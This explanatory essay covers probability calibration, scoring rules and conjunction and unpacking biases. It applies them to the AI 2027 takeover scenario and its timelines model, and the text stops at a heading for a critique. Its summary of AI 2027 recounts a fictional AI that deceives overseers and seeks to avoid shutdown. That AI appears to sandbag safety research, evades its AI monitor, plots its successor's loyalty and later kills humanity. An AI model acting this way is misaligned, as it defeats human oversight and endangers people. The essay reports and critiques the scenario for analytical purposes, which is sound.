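# Calibration of AI extinction-risk predictions: detailed takeover scenarios and the uncertainty experts express

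## Credence, calibration and the cost of detail

Predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity come in two forms. Some writers tell a step-by-step story, often with dates, in which AI systems become more capable than people and people lose control of them. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of this kind. Other people give a number, such as a 5 percent chance by 2100, and researchers gather these estimates through surveys and forecasting tournaments. The estimates vary widely. The stories are far more definite than the estimates, and it is not obvious how much belief either deserves. The tools for judging this come from probability theory, weather forecasting and the psychology of judgment, and most are older than the debate about AI.

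### The outcomes

"AI catastrophe" can refer to several different events. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people die. Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all in studies that set a threshold (one 2022 tournament used fewer than 5,000 survivors). Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least about 10 percent of the world's people, or roughly 800 million today.

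These events overlap. A permanent takeover that left everyone alive would usually count as an existential catastrophe but not as a global one, which requires a death toll. A person who used AI to design a lethal virus could cause a global catastrophe without any takeover. Extinction counts as both an existential and a global catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than either of them over the same period. People often state their p(doom), an informal term for their probability that AI ends in disaster, without defining the disaster or the period. Two people who both say 10 percent may therefore have quite different beliefs.

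### Credence and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, pointed out that people with different knowledge may properly assign different probabilities to the same event, so no single value is correct for everybody. Outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another, and does not determine their values.

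This makes a single credence hard to fault. If a forecaster gives rain a 30 percent chance and it rains, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. A long run of forecasts can show calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. The meteorologist Glenn Brier checked calibration for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which sorted 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain fell 7 percent of the time when the forecaster had put the chance below 20 percent, and only half the time when the forecaster had put it at 80 percent or more. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but the forecaster was badly overconfident at the top of the scale.

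Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning will be calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. These forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so even inaccurate forecasts can be sharp, while calibration also depends on the events. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts built from the historical average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. They endorse making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

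### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. Brier wanted one that forecasters could not game, because under existing schemes they could score better by working out which forecast would score well than by studying the weather. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the two standard formulas for a yes-or-no event. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

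- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and zero is perfect. Of the forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Here is an invented week of rain forecasts, graded with both.

| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Brier | Logarithmic |
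|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90% | rain | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Tuesday | 80% | rain | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Wednesday | 70% | dry | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 20% | dry | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Friday | 10% | dry | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.12 | 0.37 |

It rained on two of the five days. A rival forecaster who knew that rate in advance and said 40 percent every day would average 0.24 on the Brier score and 0.67 on the logarithmic score. The rival would be perfectly calibrated for the week but still lose on both scores, because they also reward distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

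If the first forecaster had said 99 percent on Wednesday instead of 70, their Brier average would rise to 0.22, still slightly better than the rival's, but their logarithmic average would rise to 1.05, much worse than the rival's. A Brier penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a mistaken forecaster approaches certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that sound scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

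Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their actual credence. If someone believes rain is 70 percent likely, a forecast of q has an expected Brier penalty of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.30 at q = 1. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q. That is smallest at q = 1, so the same person would do best by claiming to be certain of rain.

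Brier's example used ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, whereas always forecasting 30 percent would have scored 0.42. Both figures are twice what the modern yes-or-no formula gives, because Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain". All such averages need many events with known outcomes, so they are hard to apply to a disaster that is rare or can happen only once.

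### What detail costs

The conjunction rule is that several events together are never more probable than any one of them alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The rule holds whether or not the events influence each other, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens.

A long story can be very unlikely even when each of its details is likely. If a story has twenty independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all of them come true is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1.2 percent. The chance falls below 50 percent by the fourth detail.

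The details of a story are seldom independent. If one event makes the next more likely, the chance of the whole story is the chance of the first detail multiplied by the chance of each later detail given those before it. Suppose the first detail has an 80 percent chance and each of the other nineteen has a 95 percent chance once everything before it has happened. The whole story then has about a 30 percent chance. That is well above the roughly 1 percent for twenty independent details at 80 percent each, but still below the 80 percent chance of the first detail alone.

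A disaster can also be much more likely than any single story that ends in it. If thirty mutually exclusive stories each had a 1 percent chance and all ended in the same disaster, the disaster would have at least a 30 percent chance. Showing that one takeover story is improbable therefore doesn't show that takeover is improbable. Nor is the belief that takeover is likely enough reason to believe a particular account of how it would happen.

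### Why detail persuades anyway

People often judge a more detailed description to be more probable. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. When asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85 percent chose the second. That answer violates the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how well each description resembled Linda and reported the answer as a probability.

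Even experts can judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case histories, including one of a woman with a blood clot in the lungs, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in that condition, while shortness of breath is typical. In direct comparisons across five such problems, an average of 91 percent ranked the unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis and no other symptom, 60 said they had not.

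The test closest to predictions about AI took place in Istanbul in July 1982, at the Second International Congress on Forecasting. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that this complete suspension would also occur that year. Participants chose from nine categories running from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone.

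Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. This makes the result weaker evidence of bad logic but closer to ordinary reading, where a person sees one story without a plainer version to compare it with. The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* adds that people who saw only the short version had no cue to read it as "a suspension without an invasion", so that misreading can't explain the result. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the invasion gave forecasters a cause to reason from. It is easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland than to judge how likely both events are, and a high answer to the easier question raises the answer to the harder one.

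The same design gave similar results for other events. Students put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2 percent, while other students put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. The estimates were 0.22 percent for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 percent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

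It is less certain how far this applies to readers of a long scenario. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they say the results do not measure how common it is. The error is also less common when people can see that one group is part of the other. When asked for percentages, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The share who made this error fell to 25 percent when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

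A more charitable reading is that people may be ranking answers by how useful they would be if true, which favors detailed answers. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this could make the rule harder to notice. But they doubt that it explains the whole effect, since the error also appears in numerical estimates and in choices between bets, where usefulness in conversation doesn't matter.

### Breaking an event into parts

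Listing the ways an event might happen can make it seem likelier, as adding details with "and" can. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to get a higher figure than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same thing. Tversky and Koehler call this kind of listing "unpacking".

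Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on doctors. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes:

- dying in hospital: 14 percent
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26 percent
- living between one and ten years: 55 percent
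- living more than ten years: 69 percent

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the chances should add up to 100 percent, but the average answers added up to 164. Each doctor gave too much weight to the outcome they were shown and too little to the ones left unmentioned. In a separate survey at Stanford, 59 hospital doctors considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Those given two possible diagnoses put 50 percent on "none of the above". Those given three more diagnoses put a total of 69 percent on the same possibilities, which were now split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above".

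Unpacking differs from the conjunction error because listing routes to an outcome leaves its true probability unchanged, whereas adding a detail to a story lowers the story's probability. The higher judgment that unpacking produces may even be better, if the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten. The effect can therefore push beliefs about AI in either direction. People may overlook ways extinction could happen when asked a bare question about it, and may neglect the many unlisted ways things could go tolerably after reading a vivid account of it. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which would mean setting a detailed disaster scenario beside equally detailed accounts of futures without one.

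The theory predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged chances will add up to 100 percent. Redelmeier and colleagues' results fit this. Medical students gave the heart attack patient a 78 percent chance of surviving the hospital stay and a 21 percent chance of dying during it. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which pairs of judgments added up to more than 100 percent in some cases and less in others. So although unpacking is a strong tendency, it doesn't justify correcting a given estimate by a fixed amount.

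Merely imagining an event can also make people judge it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Asking some students to explain the result they had imagined made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough to produce the effect. In a companion experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major bowl game, but there was no such effect on predictions of the team's win-loss record.

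That mixed result calls for caution, though later work points the same way. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, list several studies in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely. In one, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television later subscribed more often. The usual explanation is that people judge likelihood partly by how easily an event comes to mind, so an event that is hard to picture may seem less likely after they try. According to Sherman and colleagues, how easily people can picture an event determines whether imagining it makes it seem more or less likely, and a skilled storyteller makes events easier to picture.

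### Scenarios and forecasts

Detailed scenarios can still be useful. A forecast attaches a probability to a claim definite enough to check, while a scenario describes in detail one way the future could go and need not be likely as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

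Planners mostly use detailed scenarios to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes how this works in defense. Planners work out a response to a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They look for situations that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would require preparation. Planning for a hard case often produces tools that also work in easier ones. A probability alone is less useful, because an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about which actions would change that chance. On this view, a planner can reasonably spend months on a scenario with a 1 percent chance of coming true, as long as nobody treats the work as evidence that it will.

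When Sarma and colleagues published their review, no forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive could have been proved right, because its arrival is a one-time event that had not happened. They define AGI primarily as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. An analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Many forecasters now have good records on short-range, well-specified questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test score by a given year, but Sarma and colleagues warn that this skill may not carry over to distant, loosely defined events. AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters, generalists with top records on short-range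 questions, usually lack the technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for giving either group's forecasts more weight. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and predictions of specific dates as a weak one.

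## AI 2027: a month-by-month story and the odds its authors gave it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely read accounts of an AI takeover. Published on April 3, 2025, it follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to the death of almost everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. According to the forum post *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks, including US Vice President JD Vance.

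### From coding assistants to a committee vote

In the story, progress accelerates because AI does AI research. AI 2027 measures this with a "progress multiplier", the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help divided by its speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 with a model called Agent-1. The multiplier is 3 by January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 by September, when the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

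China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, when it begins to nationalize its AI research. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AI 2027 describes the theft in detail, including the file sizes. The thieves use an insider's credentials to break into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of the model from each, all in less than two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. From then on, anyone at OpenBrain who argues for caution is told that the Chinese are only months behind.

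In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which is better than the best human programmers, and runs 200,000 copies of it. "AI 2027" credits two technical advances. The first, "neuralese", lets Agent-3 reason by passing long lists of numbers back to itself. Without it, a language model that reasons at length has to write its intermediate thoughts as text, and each token (a word or part of a word) carries only about 17 bits of information. The lists might carry a thousand times as much, but people can't read them. The second advance is a training loop in which Agent-3 uses a lot of computing power to work out good answers, OpenBrain trains it to reach the same answers quickly, and the process repeats with the improved model.

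Human control weakens gradually. OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at tasks and can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer, so the models learn to appear honest. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better than any human at AI research. Nobody at OpenBrain intended its goals, which are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It also has the job of designing its successor, Agent-5, and secretly plans to make that model loyal to Agent-4.

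In the story, OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 may be deceiving it. Agent-3, which monitors the newer model, discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do that work badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress sends out subpoenas. The White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

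### Two endings

At this point the reader picks an ending. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful, and officials come to depend on its advice. In 2028 it warns of a Chinese buildup to persuade the US military to let it design and build weapons, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. By the end of that year, AI-run factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor that is supposed to serve everybody but serves only the two AIs, which designed it. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its expansion, the successor spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with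 a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain returns to models that reason in readable English, catches them misbehaving, and learns from this how to build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI still has goals of its own, but it is weaker, and the two sides reach a deal. Most people do well, though a very small group holds most of the power. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post announcing the project, Alexander thought "technofeudalism" was a fair description of that sort of outcome.

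The authors wrote the race ending first. They kept asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular outcome, and threw the draft away and started again many times. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful future that began from roughly the same premises. Lifland gave further reasons in August 2026 on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Assuming success and working out what it would require helped the team see which decisions mattered, and they had worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. The hopeful ending was harder to write than they expected. They tried for some time to write a version in which making AI safe took more than two or three months of delay, but they could not find a believable path through the geopolitics. The published version therefore needs more luck than they would like.

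The second ending shows that the authors were uncertain, but presenting two endings may lead readers to think both are equally likely. The authors thought the race ending was more likely, though they did not say by how much.

### The odds behind the steps

*AI 2027* contains many numbers, including a net approval rating of minus 35 percent for OpenBrain, but few of them are probabilities. The table below lists the main steps in the story with what Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote about them in the text and footnotes, plus one figure that Lifland gave on AXRP.

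| Step | Date in the story | Likelihood, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | February 2027 | No figure |
| AI outperforms the best human coders | March 2027 | 2027 is among the most likely years |
| AI reasons in a form people can't read | March 2027 | Expected, but readable reasoning is "also possible" |
| AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything | During 2027 | Roughly the median guess; could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower |
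| Agent-4 has the particular goals described | September 2027 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" (Lifland) |
| OpenBrain catches Agent-4 scheming | September 2027 | "Very plausible" that it would not |
| The committee votes to continue | October 2027 | More likely than slowing down; no figure |
| AI kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | No figure, but "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent |

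Only one step has a percentage, which Lifland gave from memory sixteen months after publication. It is for the specific guess that the AI would come to want things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and resources, for their own sake. Lifland said the number was low because AI goals are so hard to predict that any particular answer is unlikely to be right. The verbal hedges are harder to use because no scoring rule can grade "quite plausible", which one reader may take to mean 20 percent and another 60 percent.

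Some of the hedges also describe a more dangerous world than the story does, while others describe a safer one. If OpenBrain had failed to catch Agent-4, there would have been no memo and no vote. If Agent-4 had cared a little about people, they might have survived the loss of control. AI 2027 also says that if the AIs that first automate AI research still reason in plain English, their misbehavior will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic.

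The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, which made it their mode. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50 percent, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Modes often come before medians in such forecasts because an invention can't arrive earlier than today but can arrive decades late. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 percent thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance that it will end without AGI.

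At publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, so he gave it less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's median was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20 percent chance of events moving at least that fast.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the probability of the whole story. If the AI's goals don't depend on the date, multiplying a 20 percent chance of the pace by a 10 to 20 percent chance of the goals gives 2 to 4 percent. The story also requires the theft, the vote and the biological weapons, which can only lower that figure. The two inputs come from different people, one of them speaking loosely, so the result is only a rough guide. It also covers only this story, so it isn't a probability of AI takeover in general. AI with different goals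 could take over in 2034 by another route, and Lifland told AXRP that the team considered the final outcome overdetermined once everyone had deferred to misaligned AIs and let them run everything.

### Detail, plausibility and missing surprises

On AXRP, Lifland said the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He acknowledged that specific statements are less likely to be true than vague ones, but they give people something to examine. For the large questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far government would get involved, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. They then filled in particulars they knew were unlikely, as any account of the future must.

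A scenario that always follows the most likely next event leaves out unlikely events, even when at least one of them will probably happen. Lifland gave the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. An author who wrote down the best guess for each month would never include a strange event, but over the 60 months from mid-2025 to mid-2030, the chance of at least one is about 84 percent (1 − 0.97^60).

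The uneventful version is still more likely than any other single version. A future whose only surprise comes in March 2028, for instance, has a probability of about 0.5 percent. So an author has to choose between the most likely story, which has fewer surprises than the future probably will, and a more typical story with a specific surprise that almost certainly won't happen. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, but he pointed out that each one they added would have given critics another unlikely event to mock.

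AI 2027 includes some of the wars, scandals and laws that critics often say it leaves out. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked for "a stay of execution" if a nuclear war broke out before 2027, and expected all of the authors to agree that such a war would delay the story. The plot has a newspaper scandal, a congressional investigation, a 10,000-person protest in Washington and an attempt by OpenBrain's rivals to get it regulated. In the footnotes, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president to stop the company. When AI becomes the administration's second-highest priority, the highest is whatever crisis is under way, "maybe an arms buildup around Taiwan" or a new war in the Middle East.

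But these crises only take up the president's time, and the multiplier keeps climbing. Taiwan's largest chipmaker supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips in the story, so a real war there could set the schedule back by years. Some shocks would push the other way, since a frightened government might spend more on AI, but it is easier to think of events that would delay a plan this fast than of events that would speed it up. A story in which shocks have no effect will therefore tend to have dates that are too early. A probability distribution can allow for unspecified delays with a later median, as the authors' does. Kokotajlo has also put a 10 to 20 percent chance on a long plateau in AI progress, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, but no branch of the scenario includes one.

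### A hypothesis to argue with

The authors called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They still thought it was worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Writing out what happens next raised questions they had not considered and made some possibilities seem more or less likely than before. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios, and argued that concrete predictions and public disagreement would let people check years later who had been right.

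Some of the arguments that followed were as specific as they had hoped. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published a critique arguing, among other things, that individuals need AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In the forum discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there would be no such AI to hand out. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell if an AI was aligned. They could not have found this disagreement by comparing only their values of p(doom), because it concerns a single technical step.

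This is a good defense of the scenario as a research tool, but the authors claimed more for it. They write in the foreword, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and cite Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he published a similar scenario running to 2026, in which he correctly predicted AI systems that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. Alexander also listed some misses. The chip restrictions came in 2022, two years earlier than predicted, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The 2021 scenario was impressive for its date, but we can learn little about calibration from one success.

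*AI 2027* was also meant to persuade. Lifland said on AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument, and that they are more likely to finish it. He was describing an advantage, but it closely resembles the effect that Tversky and Kahneman measured in Istanbul, where analysts gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break when a story explained it. Readers who finish *AI 2027* thinking takeover is more likely may have learned about a real possibility they had overlooked. They may also be responding to the storytelling, and they can't easily tell the two apart.

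### The title and the "delayed" doomsday

Critics objected that the title and format made the authors seem more confident than they were. The title gives a year, the chapter headings are months, and a panel of changing statistics runs alongside the text. The *New York Times* ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

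AI 2027 warns in boxes in the text that its authors' uncertainty grows substantially after 2026 and again in late 2027, when they have to guess the strategies of AI systems more capable than people. According to the first footnote of the original web page, their medians were later than the story's dates. In his launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander explained that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it "would be annoying". Lifland has likewise said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

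So it would be unfair to accuse the authors of concealing what the date meant, but the objection that they signaled it poorly is stronger. The date was in the title, while the explanation was in a footnote or on a blog. In the foreword to the PDF edition, they wrote that "much of this is guesswork" but didn't mention that 2027 was a mode, the single most likely year. They moved the explanation into the website's foreword only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Building a story around the most likely year is reasonable if readers know that's what the date means, but many evidently didn't.

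In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates, *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner used nearly the same headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) took a similar line. The Irish Examiner reported that the new forecast set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence, which looks like a seven-year delay when compared with the year in the scenario's title.

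Later that month the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group explained that several outlets had compared the old mode with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. The outlets had also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default settings were Lifland's. Comparing medians with medians gives a much smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. *Inc.* wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, when even in the race ending people survive until 2030.

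The reporters were right that both men now expected AGI later than before. But some had the information they needed to avoid the error. The Irish Examiner, for example, quoted a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer still. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

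## The model behind AI 2027 and how its forecasts have fared

The forecast year in *AI 2027* predates the model published to support it. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, according to the AI Futures Project, and the team began the first draft of the story in January 2024. The model appeared alongside the story in April 2025, in a research supplement by Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting firm FutureSearch. It covers one early step of the plot, the arrival of AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and does not address the goals or behavior of such AI. But it came with numbers and code, so outsiders could check it far more closely than they could check the story.

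### How the model worked

The milestone in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is a "superhuman coder". A company with one could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not cover deciding which experiments are worth running.

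The simpler of their two methods extends a trend in "time horizons". METR, a research group that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI. A system has an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was at that level. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though the faster figure rested on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months.

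They also had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks. For the shape of the trend, Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time; 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before; and 10 percent to growth in which each doubling takes 10 percent more.

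A computer then ran the model thousands of times. Each run drew a value for every uncertain input, picked a type of growth according to those weights, and recorded when the superhuman coder arrived. The forecast is the spread of those arrival dates. Each run also included a feedback loop in which better AI sped up AI research. In Lifland's median case, AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Because of this feedback, even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

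Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the months needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. The gaps include handling large codebases, working without automatic feedback, and a 5.5-month allowance for anything the forecasters had not thought of. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and the FutureSearch forecasters' estimates add up to about 75.

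The table gives each forecaster's median date for the superhuman coder in April 2025, with 80 percent ranges in parentheses.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

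Lifland's overall median was two to three years later than his models' outputs, mostly because he expected factors the models left out to cause delays. Both methods assume no war, pandemic, government slowdown or serious supply-chain trouble, and much the same shocks have no effect on the scenario's timetable.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve follows from the rule that each doubling takes 10 percent less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.65, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

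t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total never passes 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, and a curve that starts in March 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028. Solving for n gives the horizon H at any earlier time t, where H₀ is the horizon at the start:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

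H₀ only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect the date when the curve reaches infinity. That date depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shorten. The next table shows how much the rate matters, assuming a start of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months, and no help from AI in research. Lifland's 10 work years are about 16 doublings from that start.

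| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent longer | 168 | never |
| Same length | 73 | never |
| 5 percent shorter | 51 | 90 |
| 10 percent shorter | 37 | 45 |
| 15 percent shorter | 28 | 30 |

### titotal's critique

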